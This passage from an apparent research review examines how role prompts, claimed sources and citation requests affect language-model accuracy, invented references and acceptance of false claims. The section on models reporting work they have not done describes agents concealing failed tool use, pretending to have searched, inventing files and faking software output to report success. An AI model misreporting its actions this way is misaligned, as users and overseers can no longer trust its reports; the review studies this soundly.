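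Some of these numbers may be misleading. Llama's 21.8% in social sciences is below the 25% expected from random guessing, yet the same persona lowered its scores on other subjects by only about six points. For MMLU, Hu and colleagues placed the persona before five worked examples and took whichever of the letters A to D the model gave the highest probability, instead of having it write out an answer. If the persona made Llama favour one letter regardless of the question, its score would drop sharply even if it had lost no knowledge.

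Another oddity is that the text reports losses for Qwen in all four subject groups, but in the full results Qwen's scores with the science and humanities experts are identical to its default scores, at 68.3% and 63.6%. All of the loss in those results comes from the two groups that used the helpful persona. Either the two experts had no effect on Qwen, or someone copied the baseline into the wrong row.

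Hu and colleagues suggest that a persona puts the model into an instruction-following mode at the expense of factual recall, though they did not test this directly. The explanation fits their observations that longer personas did more damage and that the damage was greater in models with more training to follow system prompts. But extra text before the examples could do harm even if it described no role. Testing a neutral paragraph of the same length would separate the two explanations.

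Personas did improve some other results. A long "Safety Monitor" persona raised the refusal rate for harmful requests from 53.2% to 70.9% on one test, or about 14 more refusals out of 79 requests. Refusing harmful requests is a different skill from declining a factual question because the answer is unknown. Expert personas improved style only in some cases. They raised Qwen's ratings for written answers on science and reasoning but lowered them for programming, and Mistral's ratings fell in all eight categories.

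### Why the results differ

Zheng and colleagues found that no role significantly affected Qwen2.5-7B, while Hu and colleagues found that roles lowered its score by several points on questions from the same test. Much of this difference may come from how each study had the model answer. Zheng and colleagues gave the model one question and asked for a number, whereas Hu and colleagues put a persona before a series of worked examples and compared the probabilities of letters. The examples already show the model what to do, so a persona can interfere without adding anything useful.

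Hu and colleagues also used much longer descriptions and nearly six times as many questions, which makes a small loss easier to detect. The more favourable results in *Principled Personas* come mainly from expert personas written for each question. Its short, fixed expert personas had little or no effect, which matches what Zheng and colleagues found.

How much a persona appears to help also depends on the baseline. When Hu and colleagues removed Llama-3.1-8B's default system prompt, which they describe as focused on safety, the model's MMLU score fell from 68.4% to 64.0%. A persona would therefore look better compared with no system prompt than with the default. Developers who replace a default prompt with their own should test it against both the default and an empty prompt.

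In the four studies, a short role made little difference to multiple-choice accuracy, and a long or irrelevant one sometimes lowered it. None of the studies tested a leading model from 2025 or 2026, and their results show no clear trend that could be extended to newer models. In Luz de Araujo and Roth's study, GPT-4 had the smallest gap between its best and worst personas, at 4.6 points, which suggests that stronger models' accuracy varies less with the persona. But in Zheng and colleagues' experiment, more roles lowered accuracy for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 than for the 8-billion-parameter version.

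### Invented content in written answers

A user who asks for a more factual answer usually wants one without invented names, dates or references. Multiple-choice tests can't measure how often a model invents these, because it only has to choose among given options. A model that replies with a single number also has no room to invent supporting details. *Principled Personas* includes mathematics problems with written solutions but scores only the final answer.

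The closest evidence in these studies comes from MT-Bench, which Hu and colleagues used to rate written answers. It has 80 questions, ten in each category. Another language model gives each answer a single rating from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth and clarity combined, so an answer with a better layout and one more false statement could receive a higher rating. Hu and colleagues attribute Qwen's 0.6-point gain on science questions to a format the judging model preferred, and say the persona added no new factual knowledge.

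Hu and colleagues had models grade their own answers and concluded that this rewarded long, step-by-step answers regardless of whether they were correct. When Mistral-7B rated its own answers one at a time, its ratings favored the answer from its mathematician persona in 68 out of 100 cases. But on MT-Bench's mathematics questions, that persona lowered a separate judge's average rating from 9.05 to 6.10. One question asked for the probability of rolling at least 3 with two dice. Mistral correctly answered 35/36 without the persona, but with it counted nine outcomes with a total below 3, when there is only one.

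Longer answers also give a model more chances to be wrong. If each factual claim is true with probability 0.95, independently of the others, an answer with five claims has a 23% chance of containing at least one false claim, and an answer with ten has a 40% chance. If an expert role makes the model write twice as much, the user sees more errors, even though the model's reliability on each claim and its multiple-choice score stay the same.

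A role may also affect how closely readers check the answer. Luz de Araujo, Röttger and their co-authors warn that an expert persona could lead users to overestimate a model's reliability, though they did not test this on people. To measure how a role affects the amount of invented content, researchers would need to ask a model the same open questions with and without the role and check every claim in its answers. They would also need to report refusals, the number of false claims per answer, and the share of all claims that are false.

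## An assistant that is told it uses Wikipedia

The example prompt gives the model a role and a source together, and there is very little direct evidence about that combination. To find out whether the two parts help or hinder each other, researchers would have to try four versions of a prompt on the same questions. If A is accuracy, the effect of combining the parts is

> Interaction = A(role and source) − A(role only) − A(source only) + A(neither)

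If a role alone added nothing, a source alone added one point, and the two together added three, the interaction would be two points.

The studies of personas compared "role only" with "neither". When Weller and colleagues asked ChatGPT for short answers, their request began by telling the model that it was highly intelligent, so they were comparing "role and source" with "role only". Some smaller models got a request with no role, but it named Wikipedia only after they had answered. Their study therefore can't show how the role and the source interact.

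The paper's figures for quoting give limited evidence about the role's effect. The role was part of the formatting instructions for short answers, so ChatGPT seems not to have had it for the ELI5 questions. The instruction to use only information attributable to Wikipedia raised QUIP-Score, which measures wording shared with Wikipedia, about as much on ELI5 as on TriviaQA and Natural Questions, where ChatGPT also had the role. ChatGPT apparently didn't need the role to quote more. There is no similar comparison for accuracy.

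### Claims of expertise or a lookup

"Answer according to Wikipedia" is an instruction, while "You use Wikipedia as your reference" describes what the model supposedly does. Three of the prompts that Weller and colleagues tried on ChatGPT in 2023 are closer to the second kind, because one claims expertise, one claims that a lookup has been done, and one asks for a lookup. The table gives the results in percent.

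| Text after the question | TriviaQA exact match | Natural Questions exact match | HotpotQA F1 | Natural Questions QUIP | HotpotQA QUIP | ELI5 QUIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.8 | 32.9 | 35.7 | 32.8 | 28.3 | 24.1 |
| "As an expert editor for Wikipedia, I am confident in the following answer." | 73.2 | 30.2 | 35.3 | 33.0 | 28.7 | 25.5 |
| "I found some results for that on Wikipedia. Here's a direct quote:" | 70.1 | 27.6 | 33.1 | 33.8 | 28.1 | 27.2 |
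| An instruction to go to Wikipedia's web address "and find direct quotes to answer the question" | 72.7 | 31.7 | 35.5 | 32.9 | 30.4 | 25.8 |

All three prompts lowered the score on every set of short-answer questions. On TriviaQA they did worse than any other prompt in the study, including the instructions to use Reddit or Github. Out of about 7,000 questions, ChatGPT gave about 320 fewer matching answers with the expert editor prompt and about 540 fewer with the claimed lookup, far more than chance would explain. The best plain instruction added only about 70.

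Quoting from Wikipedia mostly held steady or rose. The prompt that claimed a lookup raised QUIP-Score on ELI5 by 3.1 points, more than "Answer according to Wikipedia" did, but its answers were the least accurate of all. Resemblance to Wikipedia was therefore a misleading guide to the accuracy of these answers.

Nobody has tested why the scores fell, but the answer format is an obvious possible cause. ChatGPT was supposed to give a few words, a semicolon, and then an explanation. "Here's a direct quote:" could prompt it to write a whole sentence instead, and the instruction to visit the site ended with "Response:" and an opening quotation mark. If ChatGPT started with a quotation, exact match would count the answer as wrong even if the quotation contained the right name. Weller and colleagues attribute the low scores of two smaller models to the same kind of problem, because those models wrote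 "the answer is..." instead of the answer alone. F1, which gives partial credit, fell proportionally less than exact match under all three prompts, which fits this explanation, though it comes from a different set of questions.

The format explains the expert editor prompt's result less well, since that prompt doesn't ask for a quotation. The prompt may not have made clear to ChatGPT who was speaking. A base model would continue from "I am confident in the following answer" with an answer, but a chat model receives the sentence as part of a user's message. It might respond as if the user were the expert and had forgotten to include the answer.

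ChatGPT may also have refused more often, which would lower exact match. It had no access to Wikipedia's site in these experiments, so an honest reply to the instruction to go there would be to say it couldn't. If confident wording instead made the model refuse less often, that couldn't explain lower accuracy, because a guess never scores worse than a refusal.

The mixture account suggests another explanation, though it looks less likely than the one based on format. Sentences such as "I found some results for that on Wikipedia" appear in forum posts, not in encyclopedia articles, so the claimed lookup might have moved weight from Wikipedia to people who talk about it. But ChatGPT's QUIP-Score on Natural Questions rose by one point here, whereas it dropped by about six points when the researchers named Reddit.

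Reading a few hundred of the answers would probably settle most of this. Until then, the results are a good reason to avoid these particular sentences, but they don't show that a Wikipedia role reduces ChatGPT's knowledge. The example prompt also differs from all three because it addresses the model as "you" and comes before the question.

### "This is a Wikipedia passage about..."

In *SelfCheckGPT*, Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023) counted the false statements in text that a model had written as Wikipedia passages, which they used to test a hallucination detector. They gave Text-Davinci-003, a version of GPT-3, the prompt "This is a Wikipedia passage about", followed by a name and a colon. Weller and colleagues' "only" instruction had improved this model's accuracy more than any other model's.

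The researchers drew 238 names at random from a collection of Wikipedia biographies, using only the fifth with the longest opening paragraphs to avoid very obscure subjects. Length is only a rough guide to fame, since a minor politician may have a long entry. GPT-3 wrote about eight sentences on each subject, 1,908 in all, and annotators gave each sentence one of three labels.

| Label | Meaning | Sentences | Share |
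|---|---|---|---|
| Major inaccurate | Entirely hallucinated and unrelated to the subject | 761 | 39.9% |
| Minor inaccurate | Related to the subject but partly false | 631 | 33.1% |
| Accurate | The information is correct | 516 | 27.0% |

Nearly three quarters of the sentences contained something false. Many passages had no accurate information about the real person, and these formed a large peak in the distribution of scores.

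The labels are fairly reliable. Two annotators marked 201 of the sentences, and when both kinds of inaccuracy are counted as one, their agreement was 0.75, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When the annotators disagreed, the researchers kept the harsher label, which slightly exaggerates the error rate but affects at most a tenth of the sentences.

Manakul and colleagues used only one prompt, having no reason to try a second, so their data can't show whether the word "Wikipedia" made GPT-3 more or less accurate than "Tell me about" would have. The data do show that the Wikipedia prompt didn't prevent errors when the model lacked the facts. The prompt may have added errors, because a Wikipedia biography normally gives dates, places and jobs, and a model that imitates one has to write something for each. This is a guess, and testing it would require a prompt that let the model write less.

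GPT-3's uncertainty was partly visible in the lower probabilities it tended to assign to words in false sentences. The detector relied on a related sign, that facts GPT-3 had learned would tend to recur and invented ones would vary if the researchers ran the same prompt 20 more times with some randomness. Someone who runs the prompt once can't see this variation, because they get only one article, written confidently throughout.

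Text-Davinci-003 dates from 2022, and a current chat model might decline to write about a person it doesn't recognise. But this prompt is worded as a request for a continuation rather than an answer, and Claude 3.5 Haiku invented a sport for Michael Batkin when completing a sentence but not when answering in the chat format. A newer model might therefore still invent more when asked to write a Wikipedia article than when asked to answer a question from Wikipedia.

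### Ali, who was in class last week

A prompt can also tell the model to make statements that can be cited, without naming a source. Magee, Arora and Munn (2022), in *Structured Like a Language Model*, interviewed three chatbots they had built on Text-Davinci-002, an earlier version of the same model. They introduced one, Ali, as "a bot committed to making truthful statements that can be cited", and also allowed logical inferences from those statements.

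The model, as Ali, claimed to have been "in class last week", although there was no class. Both interviewers repeatedly objected that they hadn't seen Ali there, but the model maintained the claim for a long time before conceding that there might be some evidence against it. It was then asked about honesty in general and replied that no scenario would justify deception.

The method probably encouraged the story. Every interview opened with questions about the bot's life, goals and personality, and the most likely continuation is an answer from someone who has these things. The researchers' software also copied the earlier exchanges into each new prompt, so once the class was in the transcript, a consistent character would keep referring to it. In trial interviews, bots with other introductions had also made up professions and interests.

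A second bot, introduced as "a helpful expert" on automation, AI and psychoanalysis, remained helpful in invented scenarios even when that meant being less truthful. This is a small reason for caution about the first sentence of the example prompt, since a model can be helpful by going along with a user's fiction.

Ali's commitment to honesty was also easy to undo. With leading questions, many beginning with "and", the interviewers got the model to agree that making a chatbot lie could sometimes be ethical. Magee and colleagues compare their interviews to speculative media analysis, and they had no version of Ali without the sentence about truth, so they couldn't test its effect. The sentence may have reduced false claims, but it didn't prevent Ali's false claim about its own activities, which is the kind of claim that "You use Wikipedia" encourages.

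### Models that report work they haven't done

Models from 2025 and 2026 still make false claims about their own activities, including claims about sources. The closest case to a pretended Wikipedia lookup involves OpenAI's GPT-5.1. According to an OpenAI text quoted by the forum user Jayjader, a bug in training rewarded the model for superficial use of web tools. It learned to use its browser as a calculator "while behaving as if it had searched", and this made up most of its deceptive behaviour after its public release. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) still lists this behaviour, as "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations", among those OpenAI checks for before a release.

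In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 11 models 200 tasks involving broken tools, unhelpful files or missing documents. In one group of tasks, the model had to answer from a file that it couldn't open. On average, the models gave an answer without mentioning the failure or the real source 62.5% of the time. GPT-4.1 had the lowest rate, at 27.5%, while GPT-5's rate was 62.5%. In one run, a model searched for the dose of a blood thinner, recorded that it had found none, and then reported a specific dose anyway.

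In another group of cases, the requested file was unreadable but a similar one was in the same folder. The models answered from the substitute without saying so 53.6% of the time. Users of the example prompt have reason to worry about this, because an answer "from Wikipedia" may come from anything in the training text. When the requested document didn't exist online, the models made up a file and presented it as the real one in 45% of cases. GPT-5 always labelled such files as synthetic.

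Two changes to the prompt helped. Many tasks required the answer in a fixed form, such as one of several options. Removing that requirement lowered the rate of unreported failures for DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus from 87.5% to 47.5%. Explicitly telling the model not to guess and to report problems lowered a similar rate from 63.8% to 25.0% for DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus and from 83.3% to 50.0% for Kimi K2. Guo and colleagues used GPT-5 as the judge, and each model did only about 40 tasks of each type, so small differences between models mean little.

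Newer models vary widely in how often they misreport what they did. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave nine models everyday computer tasks, such as returning a purchase or tidying an inbox, under pressures such as a conflicting order or a limit on searches. They compared each model's reports with the record of what it had done. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a misleading report in 24.8% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 15.0%, GPT-6 Astra in 1.7% and Claude Opus 5 in none of its 472 runs.

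These rates were measured while deliberately pressuring the models, so they don't show how often the models mislead people in ordinary use. The judge was Gemini 3.8 Flash, one of the models under test, and it reached no firm verdict on about 15% of Astra's runs. But the differences between the models are too large to be due to the judge alone, so it is unwise to generalise from one current model to another.

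One of the failures closely resembles the risk Riley Goodside had to guard against in GPT-3 in 2022. GLM 5.3 FlashX was supposed to return some purchases, but the shop's software rejected its attempts. The model then wrote its own imitation of the software's output, including return numbers, and reported success.

A model may also skip an easy lookup. In *Why Didn't It Check?*, Bronder (2026) gave Qwen3-32B a tool that would have settled the question and told the model not to assume or guess. In 33 of 512 responses (6.4%), it still ended with a claim unsupported by the evidence it had seen. Gemma 4 called the tool all 512 times. Bronder tested only one setup for each model and cautions that the results don't show how common the failure is elsewhere.

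All these recent tests gave the models tools. With the example prompt alone, a model has no tools, so any claim that it checked an article is false, whatever the article says. No study appears to have counted such claims in closed-book answers from current chat models. Researchers could ask the same questions with and without "You use Wikipedia as your reference" and count how often the model says it looked something up. This would be easy to run because nobody would need to check the facts in the answers.

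## Asking for citations, and putting citations in the question

The example prompt ends with "Cite your sources." A closed-book model has no source to consult, so it generates references one token at a time, like any other text, and can invent them. Users can also put a citation in the question, for example by writing "According to the World Health Organization" before a claim, which can change whether the model accepts the claim.

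### Why references are easy to imitate and hard to recall

A scholarly reference lists authors, a year, a title, a journal, a volume and page numbers in a fixed order. A model learns this format easily because training text contains so many references. The details of any one reference are much harder to learn. A paper's page numbers, for example, can't be inferred from its subject and appear almost nowhere except in other papers' reference lists.

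In *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, Niimi (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1, without search, for five recent papers on each of 20 computer science topics and checked all 100 references by hand. Only 15 were entirely correct. Another 68 matched a real paper but had some details wrong, and 17 matched no known paper. The prompt allowed GPT-4.1 to leave an uncertain field blank but required five records and no other text, so the model had no way to decline.

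In a separate example from marketing, GPT-4.1 cited a 2010 paper called "RFM and CLV: Using Customer Data for Improved Decision Making", which doesn't exist. Niimi traced some of the authors' surnames, the first part of the title and the journal to different real publications. A reader who knew the field slightly might recognise these details and trust the reference.

GPT-4.1 did better with papers that many others had cited, which its training text probably mentioned more often. Niimi measured how similar each reference was to the real record and fitted a curve:

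> similarity = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(0.523 × ln(citations) − 2.360))

Similarity here runs from 0 for the worst match in the sample to 1 for the best. The curve reaches 0.5 at about 90 citations. Niimi places a second threshold at 1,248 citations and describes papers above it as recalled nearly word for word. But the curve reaches only about 0.80 at that point, and the study's examples of errors include papers with 3,143, 12,218 and 19,612 citations. Recall seems to improve gradually as citations increase, but it isn't reliable even for very famous papers.

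The most-cited of these errors shows how a model's strong memories of two papers can interfere with each other. Ian Goodfellow and his co-authors published "Generative adversarial nets" in 2014 and "Generative adversarial networks" in 2020. GPT-4.1 produced a third title, "Generative Adversarial Nets: A Review and New Perspectives", and listed most of the right authors.

Among the partly wrong references, GPT-4.1 recalled titles and first authors more readily than co-authors and journals. Volume and page numbers were unreliable even for well-known papers. The accuracy of the year was unrelated to citation count, and Niimi suggests that the model estimates it from when a topic was popular. A simpler explanation is that the prompt asked for "recent" papers and contained a sample record dated 2023. All four errors that Niimi prints as representative give the year as 2023, although the real papers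 date from 2020 to 2022.

GPT-4.1 recalled titles better than the other parts of a reference, and a Wikipedia reference needs little more than a title, so a model should invent fewer Wikipedia articles than journal papers. This is an inference, because the studies of invented references described here all used scholarly publications. Their rates probably overstate how often the example prompt would produce an invented reference, but they are relevant to anyone who asks for sources without naming Wikipedia.

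### Ten models and 69,557 references

Of the studies with an explicit control, *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026) tested the most models. Naser gave ten models 101 topics from structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and AI. The system prompt made each model "a research assistant" and told it to list at least eight papers, citing only those it was confident exist. These two instructions conflict when a model is confident of fewer than eight papers.

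Software looked for each reference in three scholarly databases and scored the best match from 0 to 100, based on the title, authors and year. Naser counted a reference as hallucinated if it scored below 80 for the main results, and also reported results with a threshold of 65. The table gives the percentage of references that fell below each threshold.

| Model | References | Below 80 | Below 65 |
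|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 3,555 | 11.4 | 9.3 |
| GPT-5-nano | 3,293 | 23.3 | 17.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 8,471 | 28.9 | 14.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 8,105 | 33.5 | 11.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 7,824 | 45.3 | 16.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 6,802 | 47.2 | 23.8 |
| Mistral Small 3 | 7,976 | 48.3 | 18.1 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 7,745 | 48.8 | 19.2 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 8,952 | 49.4 | 18.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6,834 | 56.8 | 22.8 |

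The headline range of 11.4% to 56.8% overstates how many references were invented. Naser had another model, GPT-4.1-mini with web search, check two samples of 75 references. It identified 71 as real in the sample with scores between 65 and 79, and eight as real in the lower-scoring sample. If these proportions hold for the whole collection, about 17% of the references were invented, compared with the 42% that fell below the main threshold. The checking model could have made mistakes in either direction.

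Most of the remaining unmatched references resembled a real title closely enough to score between 50 and 64. Naser concludes that models more often distort real references than invent them, which agrees with Niimi's results. For a reader trying to find the source, a slightly wrong title is a smaller problem than a paper that doesn't exist.

Another problem with the totals could make the rates too low. Naser reports that 74.1% of references were hallucinated when he asked for recent papers and 55.0% when he asked for the most important ones. An average of those two figures must lie between them, but the overall rate is about 42%.

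The gap may come from references in a third task, in which Naser had the models pick the five most relevant papers from a list. The study's total of 15,150 responses implies that each model got about 606 of these prompts and about 606 open requests for at least eight papers. A model that gave exactly eight references per open request and five per list would produce 7,878, close to the totals for most of the models. If every paper on the supplied lists counted as real, the overall rate would be about 40%.

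This explanation would also change what GPT-5-mini's result means. Picking five papers from each list would account for 3,030 of its 3,555 references, so its low rate might come mainly from copying real titles out of the prompt. But Naser doesn't report the tasks separately, and one of his statistics is evidence against this explanation. For a comparison of two groups, the number of items equals χ² ÷ V², where χ² and V are standard measures of how strongly two things are associated. His values of 917.6 and 0.115 give about 69,400, nearly the whole collection. If the comparison of recent and important papers covered every reference, the overall rate of 42% would be impossible, and this conflict remains unresolved.

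### The control with no citations

Naser also asked the models to explain the same topics without giving references. None of the 3,030 responses contained a formal citation. He concludes that citation hallucination comes from the prompt and isn't an intrinsic tendency of the models.

The control prompt told the models twice not to cite anything, rather than just leaving out the request for citations. The result therefore shows that all ten models followed an instruction to leave out references. They might have included some if the prompt had asked for an explanation without mentioning citations, but Naser would have needed a third condition to test that.

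Still, a user who doesn't need references can avoid invented ones by telling the model not to give any. The control can't show whether the explanations were more accurate than those in answers with references, because Naser didn't score their facts.

He also found that real references tend to recur, which could help users who do need them. When a model gave the same reference in at least two of three runs, that reference matched a real paper 88.9% of the time, compared with 28.6% for references that appeared only once. Manakul and colleagues' detector uses the same idea, looking for facts that stay the same when a model writes a passage repeatedly. But papers copied from a supplied list would also recur, so this check could be less useful for requests that don't include one.

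### Requirements that make references worse

The wording of a request can make a large difference. In *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026) gave four models 144 research questions from six academic fields. The models, which could not search, wrote a short academic text with a list of references under five sets of instructions. They produced 17,443 references in all.

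The basic prompt asked for one paragraph with five references. Other versions required references from a particular range of years, asked for a survey with eight references, or told the model not to claim access to documents from its training. The last version combined all three. The table gives the percentage of references that software matched to a real publication with high confidence.

| Instructions | Claude Sonnet | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 14B |
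|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 38.1 | 23.5 | 6.8 | 9.0 |
| Range of years | 11.9 | 1.9 | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| Survey | 47.5 | 20.3 | 3.8 | 2.0 |
| No claims of access | 34.9 | 17.5 | 4.5 | 7.8 |
| All three | 10.6 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

Requiring papers from a set range of years made the references less reliable than any other single requirement did. Each range ended in 2025 and typically covered about five years, so the models had to recall papers that had little time to appear in their training text. They nearly always gave years inside the range, but most of the references weren't verifiable. An instruction such as "cite only recent sources" can therefore produce a list that looks up to date but is largely invented. Naser's higher rate for recent papers is consistent with this.

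Claude Sonnet did better when writing a survey. A broad survey may give a model more freedom to choose famous papers, which it can recall more accurately. The smaller models did worse, perhaps because they could recall fewer papers.

Some of the references that didn't match were real. The software put those with a partial match in a separate "unresolved" group, which made up 36% to 61% of the total depending on the model and instructions. Zhao and colleagues checked 35 of these by hand and found that 16 were fabricated, 4 were real, and 15 remained uncertain. Adjusting for this would raise the best result in the table from 47.5% to about 52%. It would also raise the rate of fabricated references in every case, but wouldn't change which instructions did the most harm.

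### Turning on search in GhostCite

In *GHOSTCITE*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested references from 13 models from late 2024 and 2025, with and without online search, across 40 areas of computer science. They classed a reference as invalid if they found no publication with a closely matching title. The share of invalid references ranged from 14.2% for DeepSeek V3.1 to 94.9% for Tencent's Hunyuan-A13B. A hand check of 400 references classed as invalid confirmed 392, so these rates are less affected than Naser's by the matching problem.

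Search didn't appear to help. The average rate was 52.7% without it and 54.8% with it. The rate for GPT-5 rose from 42.5% to 59.0%, while the rate for Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 fell from 75.8% to 68.1%. For nine of the 13 models, the rate changed by less than one percentage point.

Such small changes suggest that many of the models made little use of search. Xu and colleagues turned on search through another company's service and turned on step-by-step reasoning at the same time, so the comparison can't separate their effects. The first requirement in the prompt also began "Based on your knowledge", which might have led a model to answer from memory even if it could search. The comparison therefore doesn't justify their conclusion that the models' bibliographic knowledge is the fundamental limit. In Fan and colleagues' test, web search roughly halved Claude Opus 4.5's error rate, which counted unsupported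 claims as well as invalid references. Even with search, the pages a model finds may not support the claims in its answer.

The rest of the prompt made it hard to respond honestly. It required an exact number of references, between 10 and 30, and forbade apologies, explanations and empty lists. It also specified "realistic and credible references", a phrase that fits convincing fakes as well as real papers. Xu and colleagues present the rates as a controlled baseline, not as an estimate of what happens in ordinary use.

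Two of the models also appear in Naser's study, where they rank in the same order but have different rates. Under Naser's stricter threshold, 28.9% of DeepSeek V3.1's references and 33.5% of Llama 4 Maverick's didn't match, compared with 14.2% and 45.8% in Xu and colleagues' study. The two studies used different topics, numbers of references and matching rules, so a model's rate in one study may not hold in another.

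Xu and colleagues also tested whether models could recognise bad references by giving each one 100 bibliographic entries, half of them valid. With the search and reasoning settings turned on, the models classified only 38% correctly on average, when guessing would give 50%. A score so far below chance suggests that the entries were unusually misleading or that the models applied a different standard from the researchers. Still, the result gives little reason to rely on a second prompt such as "Are these references real?" when a database search can settle the question.

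### What a citation request does to the rest of the answer

Asking for citations could increase hallucination without changing accuracy. A model could give the same correct answer either way, but add several invented references only when the user asks for citations. This report counts each invented reference as a hallucination.

In Zhao and colleagues' results, GPT-4o with the basic prompt gave about five references per answer, and the software labelled 28.1% of them fabricated, or about 1.4 per answer. If the hand check of unresolved references is representative, the number rises to about 2.5. These errors would be there even if every sentence in the paragraph were true.

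None of the studies by Niimi, Naser, Zhao and colleagues, or Xu and colleagues scored the facts in answers to the same questions with and without a citation request. Their results therefore don't show whether the request makes the main answer better or worse, and there are plausible reasons to expect either.

On the mixture account, a request for references might give more weight to scholarly text, which would help with a question about a popular misconception. A model might also leave out claims it couldn't attribute to a source, which could make the answer more truthful but less informative. But a model that has just invented a study might go on to report a false result from it. Asking for five references could also make the answer longer and add claims the user didn't ask for.

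The position of the references could matter too. A list at the end can't change sentences the model has already written, although the request for it could affect them because it was in the prompt from the beginning. References within the text become part of the model's input for what it writes next, so an invented one could affect the next sentence.

Researchers could test this directly by giving a model the same questions with an instruction to include references, with no mention of references, and with an instruction not to include any. They could remove the references before the claims are judged, so that the judges wouldn't know which prompt had produced each answer. They would then check the references separately.

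### When the user supplies the citation

In *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar (2026) tested the effect of putting citations in the question. They used about 110,000 true and false claims from general knowledge, science, law and medicine, and presented each under three conditions: alone, with details of a real publication, and with an invented citation. The citations gave an author, a year and a journal or other venue.

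The hallucination rate here is the share of responses, excluding refusals, that a judge model labelled as hallucinated. The judge, Qwen3-8B, received the claim's correct truth label and information about the citation. A hallucination usually means that the model denied a true claim or accepted a false one. The rate therefore measures how the model responds to the claim, not whether it invents references, since the user has provided the reference.

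The table gives hallucination rates in percent for the seven models. The last column shows how an invented citation changed the rate on false claims.

| Model | True claim alone | True claim, invented citation | False claim alone | Change on false claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.8 | 43.8 | 39.9 | fell |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 17.6 | 37.3 | 21.0 | fell |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32.1 | 47.1 | 17.0 | fell |
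| Gemma 4 31B | 12.5 | 22.7 | 11.2 | rose |
| Phi-4 Mini | 35.9 | 40.6 | 21.5 | rose |
| Gemma 3 4B | 20.0 | 24.1 | 42.2 | rose |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 13.0 | 16.3 | 19.4 | no clear change |

An invented citation raised the rate on true claims for every model, by between 3 and 23 points. Averaged over true and false claims, both real and invented citations raised the rate. Khurana and colleagues say that true claims with invented citations had the highest rate in every model, but their own figures show a higher rate for Gemma 3 and DeepSeek on false claims with no citation.

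The overall average combines two opposite effects in some models. Claude Haiku 4.5's error rate rose by 15.0 points on true claims and fell by 6.5 points on false ones. Llama and GPT-5.4 mini followed the same pattern. These three models apparently became more likely to reject a claim when it came with an invented citation, whether or not the claim was true. They made more mistakes overall because this added more mistakes on true claims than it prevented on false ones.

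Khurana and colleagues describe the errors on true claims as a failure under "authority pressure", but suspicion of a strange citation better explains the results for Claude, Llama and GPT-5.4 mini. A model that deferred to authority should accept a true claim more readily when a source supports it. The source's prestige also made almost no difference, since an invented article in a minor journal had about the same effect as one in a leading journal. Deference is more plausible for the two Gemma models and Phi-4, which accepted more false claims, though it doesn't explain why they also did worse on true ones.

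The citations often didn't match the claims. The researchers deliberately set half of the invented ones in a different field from the claim. They had no academic citations for the general-knowledge claims, which came from a collection based on Wikipedia, so they borrowed even the "real" citations for these from science, medicine and law. A fact about a pop group could be paired with a medical paper. When the citation was invented, Llama and Claude denied or otherwise mishandled more than 77% of the true general-knowledge claims.

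Some of these responses may have been less wrong than the label implies. The judge was told that the citation was invented, so it might have marked a response as hallucinated for repeating the citation, even if the response accepted the true claim. It could also have marked down responses that questioned the source without clearly accepting the claim. Two researchers labelled a sample of 1,500 responses, and their agreement, corrected for chance, was high at 0.83 out of 1. That supports the labelling in general but doesn't show how often each kind of mistake occurred.

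The wording and placement of the citation changed the rates by 4 to 17 points, depending on the model. Starting with "According to" and the source was one of the two riskiest formats for five of the seven models. Giving only an author's name and a year was the safest for six. Here, "According to" introduces a claim the user has already made, so the result doesn't mean "Answer according to Wikipedia" is a bad instruction.

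### False claims with respected names

An earlier experiment found a much simpler pattern. *Visualizing and Benchmarking LLM Factual Hallucination Tendencies via Internal State Analysis*, which includes the claim about Led Zeppelin and baseball, used only false statements. The researchers attributed them to organisations such as the BBC and Stanford University, chosen either at random or to suit the subject. GPT-4.1 judged whether the responses contained hallucinations. The table gives the hallucination rates in percent.

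| Citation | Falcon-7B | Mistral-7B | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.5 | 34.6 | 24.0 |
| Random source | 77.9 | 53.3 | 63.6 |
| Suitable source | 70.8 | 45.8 | 61.0 |

All three models made more errors when a claim included a citation. GPT-4o-mini had the lowest error rate without a citation but by far the largest increase with one. In every model, a suitable source raised the error rate slightly less than a random one, even though a believable source might seem more likely to mislead.

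One of the claims was that a Canadian filmmaker created Darth Vader. GPT-4o-mini corrected this when the prompt gave no citation, replying that George Lucas is American. But when the prompt attributed the claim to analysts at the Associated Press, GPT-4o-mini wrote that "Canadian filmmaker George Lucas" created the character, and added an invented claim that the agency's research highlighted his influence.

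The effect varied. Another false claim was that water falling from the sky is called "erosion". GPT-4o-mini accepted this when the prompt attributed it to researchers at *Science Magazine*, but corrected it when the supposed source was the World Health Organization.

The exact rates are uncertain because the judge, GPT-4.1, made mistakes. It was right 75.2% of the time on a separate test of hallucination detection, and it couldn't check sources online. In one case, it approved the statement that the Golden State Warriors basketball team plays only in California, reasoning that the team plays its home games there. Random mistakes wouldn't easily explain an increase of about 40 points for GPT-4o-mini, but the citation could have changed how the judge read a response.

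Adding an invented citation to a false claim raised GPT-4o-mini's error rate in the earlier study and lowered GPT-5.4 mini's in the later one. OpenAI's newer model may be less likely to accept a false claim because it comes with a citation. But the studies also used different citations and judges, and many of the earlier claims were about popular culture, while the later study included law and medicine. Running both models on the same prompts would show how much the models differ.

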